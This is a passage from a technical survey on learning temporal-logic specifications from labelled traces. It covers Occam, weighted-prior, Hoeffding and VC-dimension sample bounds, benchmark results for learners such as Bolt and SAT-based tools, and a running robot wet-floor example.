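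An error of 0.1 is also a lenient target. If the robot's owner intends ¬w U g, the formula F g ∧ ¬w misclassifies one of the 27 three-step traces counted earlier. Its error on random draws from those traces is 1/27, which is below 0.1, so the learner may return it. By the same bound, it takes about 340 traces to rule out every formula of at most six nodes with an error of at least 1/27. Ruling out F g ∧ ¬w alone with 95% probability takes about 80 random traces, or one trace chosen by a teacher who knows which to show.

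Most of the 126 traces are needed because the formula is chosen after seeing the labels. If the formula is fixed in advance, |H| is 1 and 30 traces are enough. Roy and Huang use this to check the output of their active learner. They freeze the final formula, draw P fresh traces at random and have the teacher label them. With probability at least 1 − δ, either some label disagrees with the formula or its error is at most ln(1/δ)/P. For δ = 0.05, this bound is 5% after 60 tests and 1% after 300.

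The fresh traces are necessary because the learner chose the earlier ones to separate candidates, so a formula's error rate on those does not estimate its error rate on ordinary runs. But chosen traces are much better than random ones at eliminating wrong candidates. In classes of up to 5.1 million formulas, with a program as an error-free teacher, Roy and Huang's learner identified its targets exactly after ten random traces and an average of 6.2 chosen ones. For the largest of those classes, the Occam bound requires 185 random traces just to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

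### Which formulas to count

Counting formulas by syntax treats equivalent ones, such as F F p and F p, as different. The 54 formulas with at most three nodes have only 31 distinct meanings on non-empty finite traces. The bound still holds if H contains one formula for each meaning, which lowers the requirement from 70 traces to 65. The saving is small because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, so halving the class saves ln 2/ε traces, or about seven at ε = 0.1.

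Learners also merge formulas that behave alike on the sample. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes Bolt, a tool that keeps only one formula for each pattern of truth values over all steps of the sample traces. When formulas will only be combined further with ∧ and ∨, only their truth values at the first step of each trace matter, so Bolt also merges formulas that agree there. Over 780 tasks, this second merge reduced the number of formulas by a factor of 3.54 on average and 48 at most.

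These mergers speed up the search without losing solutions, but the number of merged groups cannot replace |H| in the bound, because formulas in the same group agree on the sample but may disagree on the next trace. For example, all five candidate specifications have the same first-step values on the robot's three original traces, so they fall into a single group.

The definition of size matters more. Neider and Gavran count distinct subformulas, so a part that a formula reuses is counted only once. The i-th subformula is either one of two propositions or an operator applied to earlier subformulas, so there are at most 2 + 4(i−1) + 3(i−1)² possibilities for it. Multiplying these for i from 1 to 6 gives an upper limit of about 104 million formulas, for which 215 traces are enough.

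*Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) shows that at most (4|Σ| + 20)ᵏ formulas without negation or U have size k or less, when each step of a trace carries exactly one letter from an alphabet Σ. The number of traces needed depends on the logarithm of the number of formulas, so it grows at most in proportion to k and only slowly with the size of the alphabet. Going from two letters to twenty raises the logarithm of the bound from k ln 28 ≈ 3.3k to k ln 100 ≈ 4.6k.

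### Bounds weighted by a prior

The Occam bound treats all formulas in H alike. A variant lets the designer favour some of them. Before seeing any labels, the designer gives each formula φ a positive weight P(φ), with the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights form a prior, though they need not express anyone's beliefs. The proof divides the permitted failure probability δ in the same proportions:

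1. Set ε(φ) = (ln(1/P(φ)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.
2. If φ has an error above ε(φ), it fits m random traces with probability at most e^(−ε(φ)m), which equals δP(φ).
3. Adding this up over all formulas gives at most δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula φ that fits the sample has error at most ε(φ). This bound has ln(1/P(φ)) where the Occam bound has ln|H|. The two bounds are equal when H is finite and all its formulas have the same weight, but this one also allows H to be infinite and include every LTL formula.

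A prior that favours small formulas might give the N(n) formulas of size n a total weight of 2⁻ⁿ, split equally among them. Then ¬w has weight 1/32, and if it fits 65 random traces, its error is guaranteed to be at most 0.1. The larger formula F g ∧ G¬w has weight 1/806,912, so it must fit 166 traces for the same guarantee.

Now suppose the designer, who wrote F g, lists ten plausible corrections before the person labels anything, and F g ∧ G¬w is one of them. The designer divides half the total weight equally among the ten and distributes the other half by size as before. F g ∧ G¬w now needs 60 traces. Every unlisted formula has half its previous weight, which adds ln 2 to its complexity term, so ¬w needs 72 traces instead of 65. If the correct formula isn't on the list, the designer therefore needs about seven more traces. A minimal-change prior, which favours formulas close to the original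 specification, works in the same way.

### What this implies about short formulas

Any preference among specifications gives the same kind of guarantee if it is fixed before the labels are seen. Within a class, the Occam bound does not depend on which fitting formula the learner returns. For formulas of at most six nodes, the bound requires the same 126 traces whether the learner returns the largest fitting formula or the smallest.

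*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) therefore argues that such results do not justify choosing a simple hypothesis over a complex one that fits the data equally well. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* is more favorable, arguing that if "simple" means short, the theorem comes closer to mathematically justifying Occam's razor than one might have thought possible.

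The guarantee comes from favouring a small set of formulas chosen before seeing the labels. Under any prior, at most 32 formulas can have a weight of 1/32 or more. Short formulas are a convenient set to favour because there are few of them, but ten corrections chosen by a designer or ten formulas drawn at random are also a small set. The random formulas will rarely fit the labels, however, and the guarantee is useful only when some favoured formula fits. Favouring short formulas helps if what people want tends to have a short formula. That depends on the people and on the available propositions, so counting formulas cannot establish it. For example, if the labelling function reported "arrived without touching wet floor" as a single proposition a, the owner's wish would shrink to F a.

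Sterkenburg's position fits this analysis. He attributes simplicity to hypothesis classes rather than individual hypotheses, and argues that a simpler class is better because it comes with better learning guarantees. These guarantees are relative to the class, and a class that is too small may contain nothing close to the truth, so prior knowledge limits how far to simplify. The sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026), extends the argument to methods that give up some fit for simplicity. A learner must make some such trade to benefit from the guarantees, and the argument does not assume that the truth is simple.

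He also warns that δ is commonly misread. The 95% describes the procedure before anyone draws a sample, not the formula that comes out. For example, suppose no formula in H comes close to what the owner wants, so they all have an error above 0.1. After 126 traces, the learner has at most a 5% chance of finding a formula that fits them all, as the theorem requires, but any formula it does find is bad. To conclude anything about the chosen formula, one needs a further argument, such as a judgement of how likely H was to contain something close to the intended formula.

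### The cost of wrong labels

With correct labels, one contradiction eliminates a formula. If people sometimes mislabel traces, or if no formula in H matches their wishes exactly, the learner has to compare how often formulas disagree with the labels. Frequencies take longer to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of mismatches for a fixed formula in m random traces differs from its true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). The union bound then gives

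m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

as enough traces to estimate the rates of all formulas in H to within ε. The 1/ε of the Occam bound has become 1/ε². For the 14,742 formulas, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the requirement rises from 126 traces to 665. A learner that returns the formula with the fewest mismatches needs even more. To guarantee that its rate is within 0.1 of the best in the class, the estimates must be accurate to within 0.05, which takes 2,658 traces.

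Occasional random labeling mistakes require fewer additional traces. Suppose H contains the intended formula and the person mislabels each trace independently with probability η. A mislabeled trace affects the comparison between two formulas only if they disagree on it. A Chernoff bound then multiplies the Occam requirement by 1/(1 − 2√(η(1−η))), which is 2.5 at η = 0.1, so 315 traces suffice. More labels do not correct systematic mistakes. If the owner never notices a certain puddle, the learner reproduces that oversight.

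Noise also changes what the learner should return. The weighted version of the Hoeffding bound limits a formula's true mismatch rate to its observed rate plus a penalty of

√( (ln(1/P(φ)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Structural risk minimization, which Sterkenburg defends in the 2026 paper, returns the formula with the smallest such total. With the size-based prior and ten traces, the learner would choose F g ∧ G¬w over ¬w only if it matched at least four more labels. With 1,000 traces, it would have to match 35 more. A learner with a handful of possibly wrong labels will therefore keep a small formula that contradicts several of them. This is awkward in refinement, where one rejected run may be the only evidence of a fault.

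### VC dimension

Counting formulas gives no sample-size bound for an infinite class, and a class can be infinite because its formulas have no size limit or contain real-valued thresholds. Bounds for such classes can instead use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of traces that the class shatters. A class shatters a set of traces if, for every way of labelling them as accepted or rejected, it contains a formula that fits the labels.

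For example, each of the eight possible labellings of the three one-step traces ∅, {p} and {q} can be fitted by a formula of at most four nodes. The smallest formula that accepts {p} and {q} but rejects ∅ and a fourth trace, {p,q}, is (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬(p ∧ q). It has eight nodes, so formulas with up to six nodes cannot shatter all four traces. Shattering d traces takes 2ᵈ formulas with different meanings, so the VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. For the 14,742 formulas, it is at most 13.

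Without a size limit, LTL on finite traces has infinite VC dimension, because Neider and Gavran's construction, which joins observed differences into one long formula, can fit any labelling of any finite set of traces. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a result Sterkenburg calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. Unrestricted LTL is therefore not PAC learnable.

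If 20 traces are labeled by fair coin tosses and the learner draws ten times at random from them, at least half of the traces remain unseen. The learner can only guess the labels of those traces, so its expected error is at least one quarter. Some formula matches the coin tosses, so a person could in principle have wanted exactly those labels. The same argument works for any number of draws, with twice as many traces. As with exact identification, a limit on episode length helps only in principle, because formulas without a size limit still shatter the set of all traces within that length.

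The weighted bound covers unrestricted LTL, but it gives each formula its own rate, and no single sample size works for all formulas.

Thresholds increase the required sample size much less. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued measurements over time, with atomic conditions such as x ≥ c. The formulas F(x ≥ c) for all real numbers c form an infinite class, but each one accepts a trace exactly when the maximum of x reaches c. No formula in the class can therefore accept one trace and reject another with a higher maximum, so the VC dimension is 1. A class of VC dimension d needs about d/ε correctly labelled traces, up to constants and a factor of ln(1/ε), so adding a threshold requires about as many extra traces as adding a few nodes.

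VC dimension also applies to reward functions learned from comparisons. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features. Subtracting one trajectory's feature totals from the other's gives a vector, and the answer to the comparison depends on which side of a hyperplane through the origin that vector lies. These classifiers have VC dimension d, so the number of randomly chosen comparisons needed grows with d.

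### Learners that return nearly smallest formulas

Deciding whether a formula of a given size fits the examples is NP-complete (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024, *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*), so fast learners often return a formula that is short but not the smallest. The Occam bound still applies as long as H includes every formula the learner might return.

Mascle and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for learning formulas built from X and ∧. It returns a formula at most three times as large as the smallest one that fits the traces. Suppose there are two letters and the intended formula has at most six nodes. There are 188 formulas of up to six nodes, so a learner that finds the smallest fit needs 83 traces for an error of at most 0.1. The approximate learner may return a formula with up to 18 nodes. There are about 358 million formulas of up to that size, so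 it needs 227 traces, a little less than three times as many.

For formulas built from F and ∧, Mascle and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a formula within a factor noticeably below ln n of the shortest, where n is the number of traces. Their proof lets the alphabet grow with the problem. If a learner achieved a factor of about ln n, its formulas would grow much more slowly than the sample, so the bound would eventually give a useful guarantee. A formula that lists the observed differences grows at least in proportion to the number of traces when each trace needs its own test. The class of formulas that must contain it then grows so quickly that more data never lowers the guaranteed error. In this theory, a formula generalizes when it is much shorter than the data it fits, even if it is not the shortest possible.

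Bolt does not guarantee the size of the formula it returns. It searches exhaustively up to about eight nodes and then uses ∧ and ∨ to combine the formulas it has found. The weighted bound still applies to such a learner, because it depends on the prior weight of the formula returned. Under the prior based on size, each extra node adds at most 29 traces to the required sample at ε = 0.1.

### PAC results for temporal logic

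Roy and Huang's test gives a PAC guarantee for LTLf itself. Neider and Gavran mention earlier PAC results for first-order logic and monadic second-order logic on strings, which are at least as expressive as LTL. But they say those techniques do not carry over easily to their own problem, which requires a formula that classifies every example in the sample correctly.

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound for predicting whether a fixed trajectory satisfies a new signal temporal logic (STL) formula, which is a different problem from refinement. Each training example is an STL formula labelled by whether the trajectory satisfies it. The learner predicts the label of a new formula using a kernel, a measure of similarity between formulas. Every formula assigns each trajectory a robustness, a number that is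 positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula with some margin and negative when it violates it. Two formulas count as similar if their robustness values tend to agree over random trajectories.

With probability at least 1 − δ over m randomly drawn formulas, the predictor's true error exceeds its training error by at most

Λ/√m + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ),

where Λ limits how complicated the predictor may be and so does the work that ln|H| does in a finite class. Bortolussi and colleagues typically found Λ = 40 in their experiments. For a gap of 0.05 with 95% confidence, they report a requirement of around 650,000 formulas. Putting the same values into the inequality gives about 777,000. In practice, a few hundred training formulas already gave good predictions.

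That gap of three orders of magnitude shows how pessimistic a worst-case bound can be when the examples come from a benign source, here a generator that prefers formulas with simple syntax trees. The theorem samples formulas, so it does not bound the number of labelled traces needed to identify a specification. The kernel may be more useful for refinement. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest using it to find the simple formula closest in behaviour to an engineer's faulty one. This would be a minimal-change prior based on meaning instead of syntax.

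### Assumptions that refinement breaks

All these bounds for random samples assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that later cases come from the same distribution. Sterkenburg's 2026 paper cites one statistician who considers this assumption realistic in some situations and another who is more sceptical. It adds that a shift in the domain of application threatens even the definition of error.

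Refinement usually begins when someone notices a run that went wrong, so failures are over-represented in the sample. If the person labels only failures, the formula p ∧ ¬p, which rejects everything, fits any number of them. A mixed sample does better. Suppose failures make up 1% of runs in use, and each labeled trace is equally likely to be a random failure or a random success. Successes are then about half as common in the sample as in use, and failures are 50 times as common. A formula's error in use is therefore at most about twice its error on the sample's distribution, and doubling the number of traces compensates for this factor. The calculation holds only if traces are chosen at random within each group, so it fails if the person picks the most striking failures or the ones that a search tool found.

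Labelled runs also tend to come from the current agent. Suppose the robot, trained on F g, always reaches a dry goal, where the episode ends. On such runs, ¬w U g and G¬w always agree, so if the owner intends the first, the second has zero error. The bound is correct for these runs, but a robot trained on G¬w can stand still forever, which happens in none of the labelled runs. Retraining the policy therefore changes the distribution on which the guarantee depends. When refinement proceeds in rounds, the traces are also not independent, because each round's agent depends on the labels from earlier rounds.

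The class often changes as well. Trying all formulas of size three, then four, then five is harmless if the schedule is set beforehand, because a prior can include it. This reasoning does not apply when a designer adds a proposition or template after looking at the failures. If a third proposition had been available from the start, there would have been 34,524 formulas of at most six nodes, and the bound would have required 135 traces instead of 126. Choosing among k equally large classes after seeing the data adds (ln k)/ε traces to the requirement, or 46 for a hundred classes at ε = 0.1.

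These requirements are modest, but nobody knows k, which has to count every class that the designer would have written in response to other traces. Suppose a designer studies the labels, writes down a class containing only one formula that fits them, and sets |H| to 1. The designer would then wrongly conclude that 30 of those labels are enough. Thirty labels are enough if they come from new random traces labelled after the formula is fixed and all agree with the formula, but the result applies only to the distribution that the traces came from.

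## Benchmark experiments on the smallest fitting formula

The Occam bound gives the same guarantee for every fitting formula within a size limit, so it does not favour the smallest one. Most learners still return the smallest fitting formula or one close to it, and researchers have tested them on thousands of artificial samples. These experiments show that computers can find small fitting formulas quickly, but they provide much less evidence about whether those formulas classify new traces correctly.

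### Searching with a satisfiability solver

Neider and Gavran translate the statement "some formula of size n fits the sample" into propositional logic and give it to a SAT solver. They start at n = 1 and raise n by one until the solver finds a solution, so the first formula found is a smallest fit. The search ends for any consistent sample because a formula listing the observed differences between positive and negative traces fits it, so n never needs to exceed that formula's size.

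The translation uses these true-or-false variables:

- x(i, s) is true if node i of the unknown formula carries the symbol s, such as w or F.
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right child of node i.
- y(i, t, α) is true if the part of the formula below node i holds at step t of trace α.

Some constraints force the x, l and r variables to describe one well-formed formula. Others define the operators. For example, if node i carries ¬ and its child is node j, y(i, t, α) must be the opposite of y(j, t, α) at every step. The top node must be true at the first step of each positive trace and false at the first step of each negative one.

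The solver fails at n = 1 on the robot's three labelled runs because both w and g reject the acceptable run ∅{g}. At n = 2, it puts w at node 1 and ¬ at node 2, which gives ¬w.

Neider and Gavran measure a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas. They use infinite traces that end in a repeating loop, though the method also works on finite traces. The size of the translation can grow with the cube of n and the cube of the trace length. In their experiments, each trace could be written in ten steps or fewer, including the loop, and the search frequently timed out on samples of more than about 200 traces. They therefore built a second learner that runs the same search on small random subsets of the sample and combines the resulting formulas in a decision tree. With its default settings, this learner finished all 192 test samples. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times the size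 of the smallest fitting formula, although about 70% were the same size.

### Enumeration and set cover

Newer tools often build formulas from the bottom up instead. Bathie and colleagues describe a 2024 algorithm that stores, for each formula, one bit per step of each trace. On the trace ∅∅{g}, the formula g has the bits 001. Shifting them left gives 010, the bits of X g. The formula F g has the bits 111. A computer can therefore evaluate a new formula with a few operations on the bits of its parts. The algorithm tries all formulas of size one, then two, and so on, merging those with identical bits.

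With two propositions, the number of formulas grows about sevenfold with each added node, and Bathie and colleagues found it impractical to enumerate them much beyond size eight. Their tool, Bolt, therefore switches at that size to combining the stored formulas with ∧ and ∨, a problem they call Boolean Set Cover. Each stored formula accepts a set of the labelled traces, and the task is to find a small combination of these sets, using intersections and unions, that contains all the positive traces and no negative ones. Such a combination exists exactly when, for every pair of a positive and a negative trace, some stored formula accepts the positive trace and rejects the negative one.

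Bolt searches for combinations in order of size and keeps only the 100 at each size that classify the most labelled traces correctly. It also discards many formulas that are no smaller than another formula and get no additional labels right. If the search reaches a set depth without finding a fit, Bolt splits the positive or negative traces in half, solves each half separately and joins the answers. This always produces a fit if the stored formulas allow one, but not necessarily the smallest.

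Bolt, published in 2025, is the current reference tool for this task. Bathie and colleagues compared Bolt with Scarlet, the previous leading tool for CPUs, on 15,595 learning tasks in ten families, with a limit of 60 seconds per task. The last column of the table compares Bolt's formulas with the shortest found by any tested tool.

| Family of tasks | Tasks | Solved by Scarlet | Solved by Bolt | Size of Bolt's formulas relative to the shortest found |
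|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15,595 | 11,468 | 14,374 | 1.01 |
| Common specification patterns | 81 | 74 | 81 | 1.00 |
| Ordered sequences of "until" | 2,160 | 1,188 | 2,160 | 1.00 |
| Several facts, each eventually true | 1,800 | 1,304 | 1,082 | 1.00 |
| One positive trace and slightly altered negatives | 500 | 3 | 304 | 1.16 |
| Random Boolean combinations of patterns | 1,499 | 771 | 1,440 | 1.08 |

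Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks and returned a formula of equal or smaller size on 98%. The 2024 algorithm, which runs on a graphics processor, solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks it could handle, while Bolt solved 10,259 of the same tasks.

### What NP-completeness implies

Deciding whether some formula of a given size fits is also NP-complete for several restricted fragments of LTL. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed formula fits, but a fast method for always finding one would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Boolean Set Cover is NP-complete too. Without negative traces, it becomes the classical set-cover problem, which asks for the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every element.

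Unless P = NP, then, every learner must sometimes be slow or return a formula that is not the smallest. Bolt's average size ratio of 1.01 suggests that the formula returned is usually close to the smallest, at least on these tasks. The bounds discussed earlier require only slightly more data for a slightly larger formula.

NP-completeness describes how the work grows with the problem. If the propositions and the maximum formula size are fixed, enumeration time grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the traces. The search is slow when only long formulas fit the labels, which is rare with ten labels. Roy and Huang, who count a negated proposition as one node, took about eight seconds on a desktop computer to search millions of formulas for targets of seven nodes. Someone refining a specification from a few labels is therefore more likely to get the wrong formula because too many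 formulas fit than because the search is too slow.

Showing that no other formula fits takes longer than finding the first one. Roy and Huang ran a SAT-based version of their learner on the seven-node targets with a size limit of nine. All eight runs found a correct formula within ten minutes, but only two finished in that time, because the runs also had to exclude rewritten versions of the formula. An enumeration-based run finished in 70 seconds but used 3.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 0.6 for the SAT-based version.

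### What the experiments measured

A learner can quickly return short formulas without ever returning the intended one. The table lists what each main study measured.

| Study | Running time | Size of the returned formula | Accuracy on new traces | Recovery of the generating formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neider and Gavran, 2018 | yes | yes | not tested | a remark without figures |
| Bathie and colleagues, 2025 | yes | yes | not tested | not tested |
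| *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, 2026 | yes | no | not tested | judged by inspection; none of ten recovered |
| Roy and Huang, 2026 | yes | no | up to 300 random tests per formula | all recovered when the learner kept asking |

Neither of the two large benchmark studies tested generalization. Doing so would have taken little work for most families of Bolt's tasks, where a program converts a known formula into an automaton and samples accepted and rejected runs from it. The program could have sampled another hundred of each to count the learned formula's mistakes. The family with one positive trace has no intended formula to recover, because its negative traces are copies of the positive one with a few bits changed. A good score there only means that Bolt found a short formula that separates the given traces.

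Earlier work has the same gap. Neider and Roy (2025) compare the guarantees of 13 learners in their survey, and none of these guarantees concerns new traces. They cover only whether the returned formula fits, whether the learner finds a fit when one exists, and whether the formula is as small or as strict as possible.

Neider and Gavran's decision trees provide some indirect evidence. If a tree has a single decision node, one formula learned from a small subset of the traces classified the whole sample correctly. The trees averaged 3.05 nodes when each subset contained three positive and three negative traces. The average fell to 1.47 with six of each and to 1.2 with ten of each. Neider and Gavran also noticed that the tree often contained the formula that had generated the sample.

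Ten traces of each kind were usually enough for these tasks, but the target formulas were short patterns, and the traces were random words of fixed length from the same source. The averages may also make the larger subsets look better than they are, because 8 of the 192 runs timed out with ten traces of each kind and none did with three. A robot's owner would typically have fewer labeled traces, and most of them would resemble each other.

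Roy and Huang give the most direct evidence. Their active learner's first guess is a smallest formula that fits ten random traces. The table shows how many more labels the learner needed in five runs on each of the 20 targets for which any trace was allowed.

| Nodes in the target | Runs | Extra labels needed, on average | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
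| 5 | 35 | 5.7 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 8.6 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 20 | 10.9 | 3 | 22 |

When a run needed no extra labels, only one formula, up to equivalence, fit the ten traces. In each of the 40 runs with targets of six or seven nodes, however, at least two formulas with different meanings fit all ten labels, even though the learner searched only one node beyond the target's size. Roy and Huang do not report how often the initial smallest fit was already correct, which would best show how well the preference for small formulas works.

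They did test a stopping rule in which the learner compares its current formula with only the three smallest rivals and stops if it cannot distinguish any of them from the current one. With this rule, the learner found the target in 92 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces, but in only 40 of 80 runs in simulated environments. In a simulated office, it succeeded in 5 of 35 runs. The three smallest rivals were often rewritten versions of the current formula, or formulas that no possible run could distinguish from it, while rivals with a different meaning came further down the list.

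### Ties, choice of operators and long specifications

Several formulas can tie for the smallest fit. If the person accepts ∅{g} and rejects ∅∅, the smallest fits are F g ("reach the goal") and X g ("be at the goal at the second step"), with two nodes each. The trace ∅∅{g}, in which the robot arrives one step later, satisfies F g but not X g. Neider and Gavran's learner returns whichever fit the solver finds first, though a user can ask it for others. The learner in ten Cate and colleagues' teachability proof can use shortlex order, which sorts formulas by length and then alphabetically. Renaming a proposition can then change which formula the learner returns. The proof works for any agreed order, so it gives no reason to think that shorter formulas are more likely to be correct.

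A formula's size also depends on which operators count as primitive. With G available, G¬w has three nodes and ¬w U g has four, so a learner that has ruled out ¬w will try "never touch wet floor" before "no wet floor on the way to the goal". Some definitions of LTL treat F and G as abbreviations, with F φ standing for ⊤ U φ. "Never touch wet floor" then becomes ¬(⊤ U w), which has four nodes, the same as ¬w U g. If U is unavailable, the learner cannot consider ¬w U g. Similarly, Bathie and colleagues consider comparisons of formula size between Bolt and the graphics-processor tool almost meaningless because Bolt has more operators.

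Adding an operator or a proposition therefore gives the learner information about what people are likely to want. Templates and restricted languages are designed to do this.

Long specifications are a more serious problem, because a shorter formula may fit by chance. As a rough model, suppose a wrong formula matches each label independently with probability one half. It then fits ten labels with probability 1/1,024. There are 2,134 formulas of at most five nodes over two propositions, so about two of them would fit by chance. A learner that stops at the smallest fit would therefore rarely reach an intended formula of twelve nodes. With 20 labels, chance fits start to appear at about eight or nine nodes.

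In this model, each additional node in the intended formula requires about three more labels, because the number of candidates grows sevenfold and each label halves the number of wrong candidates that still fit by chance. The model is crude because many formulas are equivalent, which leaves fewer distinct candidates, and because chance fits are more common when nearly all traces carry the same label. Still, in Roy and Huang's experiments, the average number of extra labels rose by 2.6 per node between targets of five and seven nodes, although their learner had three propositions and chose its own questions.

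The smallest fitting formula is thus a reasonable guess when the intended formula is short compared with the number of labels. This is often not the case in refinement, where the designer's original formula may have ten nodes and the person may reject only two or three runs. A search from scratch for the smallest fit would then discard most of the original formula, including requirements that nobody had objected to.

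### Tolerating wrong labels

A learner that must fit every label will also fit the wrong ones, which usually makes its formula longer. Neider and Roy describe a standard remedy based on MaxSAT, in which a solver must satisfy every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as it can. The hard constraints require a well-formed formula, and the soft ones require it to classify each trace as labelled. The learner returns the smallest formula whose errors stay within the user's threshold.

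In a tiny sample, the threshold can hide the fault that refinement is meant to correct, as it did when it readmitted the robot's original formula, F g. The sample alone cannot show whether a single rejected run is a labeling mistake or the first sign of a real problem. Asking the person to relabel that run, or to label a similar one, would give better evidence than any choice of threshold.

*Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* deals with a different error, where the label is right but a sensor recorded the trace wrongly. The learner groups each observed trace with all traces of the same length that differ from it in at most k facts. A formula fits a positive observation if it accepts at least one trace in the group, and a negative observation if it rejects at least one. The learner minimizes the share of observations that the formula does not fit.

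This makes the sample easier to fit, because any formula that fits the observed traces also fits their groups. With k = 1, even the formula w, "start on wet floor", fits the robot's sample. The accepted runs ∅{g} and ∅∅{g} might really have been {w}{g} and {w}∅{g}, while the rejected run {w}{g} might have been ∅{g}. Allowing one error per trace removes the only difference between the accepted runs and the rejected one. The study partly guards against such results by letting the user list propositions that the formula must mention.

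The evaluation had ten test cases. In each, the researchers chose a true formula, generated labelled traces from it, altered some of the recorded facts, and ran the new method and two baselines. The first baseline was Flie, a MaxSAT learner that tolerates wrong labels but assumes the traces are correct. The second was a modified Flie that also received the list of required propositions. The researchers compared the learned formulas with the true one by inspection and concluded that the new method's formulas were generally closer.

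None of the ten formulas the new method returned is equivalent to the true formula for its case. Four cases used the rule G((hot ∧ Occ) → X AC), which requires the air conditioning to be on at the next step whenever a room is hot and occupied. In three of them, the method returned G(AC → Occ), which allows the air conditioning to be on only when the room is occupied. The researchers acknowledge that this omits the temperature and reverses the implication.

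The new method's advantage over the modified baseline is also smaller than it appears from the printed formulas. In five of the ten cases, the two methods returned equivalent formulas. In one of these, the baseline returned (x₀ → x₁) U x₁ and the new method returned ¬x₀ U x₁, which accept the same traces. Much of the improvement over the original Flie may therefore come from specifying which propositions are relevant.

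Judging closeness by eye also hides large differences in accuracy between the learned formulas. When the true formula was F x₀, all three learners returned x₀, which gives the wrong answer on 47% of random five-step traces in which each fact has a 50% chance of being true at each step. When the true formula was F x₁ → (x₀ U x₁), the new method returned x₀ U x₁, which is wrong on only 3% of such traces. The researchers call their results preliminary and plan to use formal distance measures in future work.

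### Scoring size together with specificity

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, replaces the fixed threshold with a total count of bits. It adds the bits needed to write down a formula to the bits needed to write down the data with the formula's help, and selects the formula with the lowest total.

When the data are labels, the second part is a list of exceptions. Identifying the e traces that a formula misclassifies out of m takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose e items from m, plus a few bits to state e, which are the same for every formula. The first part can come from a prior, under which a formula with weight P(φ) takes log₂(1/P(φ)) bits. Under the size-based prior from the previous section, F g takes 5 bits and ¬w U g takes 12.1. The longer formula has the lower total only if removing exceptions saves more than the extra 7.1 bits.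 In a sample of ten labels, the person must reject four wet runs for this to happen. In a sample of 20, two are enough, because identifying two exceptions among 20 traces takes more bits than among ten. In both samples, a single rejection is treated as noise.

When a sample has no negative traces, the smallest fitting formula is "true", so Neider and Roy describe a method that also favors specificity. The user sets a maximum size, and the learner searches within that limit for a formula that accepts all the examples and has no stricter alternative. It starts from any fitting formula, adds a made-up negative trace to push the search towards a stricter one, and repeats this until none remains. The size limit prevents the learner from simply listing the examples, so the result depends on the limit the user chooses. The survey gives no figures on how well the resulting formulas generalize.

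Description length can weigh size against specificity without a fixed limit. A strict formula accepts few traces, so once the formula is known, it takes fewer bits to say which of them occurred. For m accepted runs of equal length, the total is

log₂(1/P(φ)) + m · log₂ A(φ),

where A(φ) is the number of traces of that length that φ accepts. The table applies this to the robot's five candidates, assuming a dry goal and three-step runs that stay dry and reach it.

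| Candidate | Bits for the formula | Three-step traces accepted, of 27 | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬w | 5.0 | 18 | 4.17 |
| G¬w | 8.5 | 8 | 3.00 |
| ¬w U g | 12.1 | 13 | 3.70 |
| F g ∧ ¬w | 15.8 | 14 | 3.81 |
| F g ∧ G¬w | 19.6 | 7 | 2.81 |

Of these five, ¬w has the lowest total for one or two runs, and G¬w has the lowest for three to 57. The formula that mentions the goal, F g ∧ G¬w, has the lowest total only from 58 runs on, because seven of the eight dry traces reach the goal and requiring it excludes only one.

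This result depends on treating all traces as equally likely, which describes a robot's behaviour poorly. If an untrained robot that stays dry reaches the goal only 1% of the time, then relative to that baseline the goal requirement saves log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per run, and two runs are enough to justify it. Specificity can therefore recover a requirement that size alone leaves out, but only with a sensible baseline for what the agent would do otherwise.

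It also favors formulas that encode coincidences. Suppose every accepted run happens to reach the goal at exactly the third step. The formula G¬w ∧ XX g, which requires this, takes 23.5 bits but accepts only four of the 27 traces. With all traces equally likely, it beats G¬w from 16 runs onwards, far fewer than F g ∧ G¬w needs. Runs from a trained agent tend to share many such features because the same policy produced them all.

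## Benchmark experiments on restricting the specification language

A preference for short formulas leaves every formula in the language available. A designer can instead remove some formulas in three ways before anyone labels a trace. The designer can drop operators, which leaves a fragment of temporal logic. They can fix part of the formula with a template and let the learner fill in the rest. They can also add constraints that the finished formula must meet, such as mentioning the goal.

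### What each restriction removes

Suppose the robot's designer is sure that reaching the goal matters and fixes the template F g ∧ G(condition). The condition may use g, w and Boolean operators, but not temporal operators. This rules out ¬w and G¬w, which fit the examples but don't require reaching the goal.

A condition allows or forbids each of four kinds of step: ∅, {g}, {w} and {g,w}. The accepted run ∅{g} shows that the condition must allow ∅ and {g}. The rejected run {w}{g} reaches the goal and its second step is allowed, so the condition must forbid {w}. The labels don't determine whether the condition allows {g,w}, but if the goal is dry, no run contains that step, so the two labels leave a single formula, F g ∧ G¬w.

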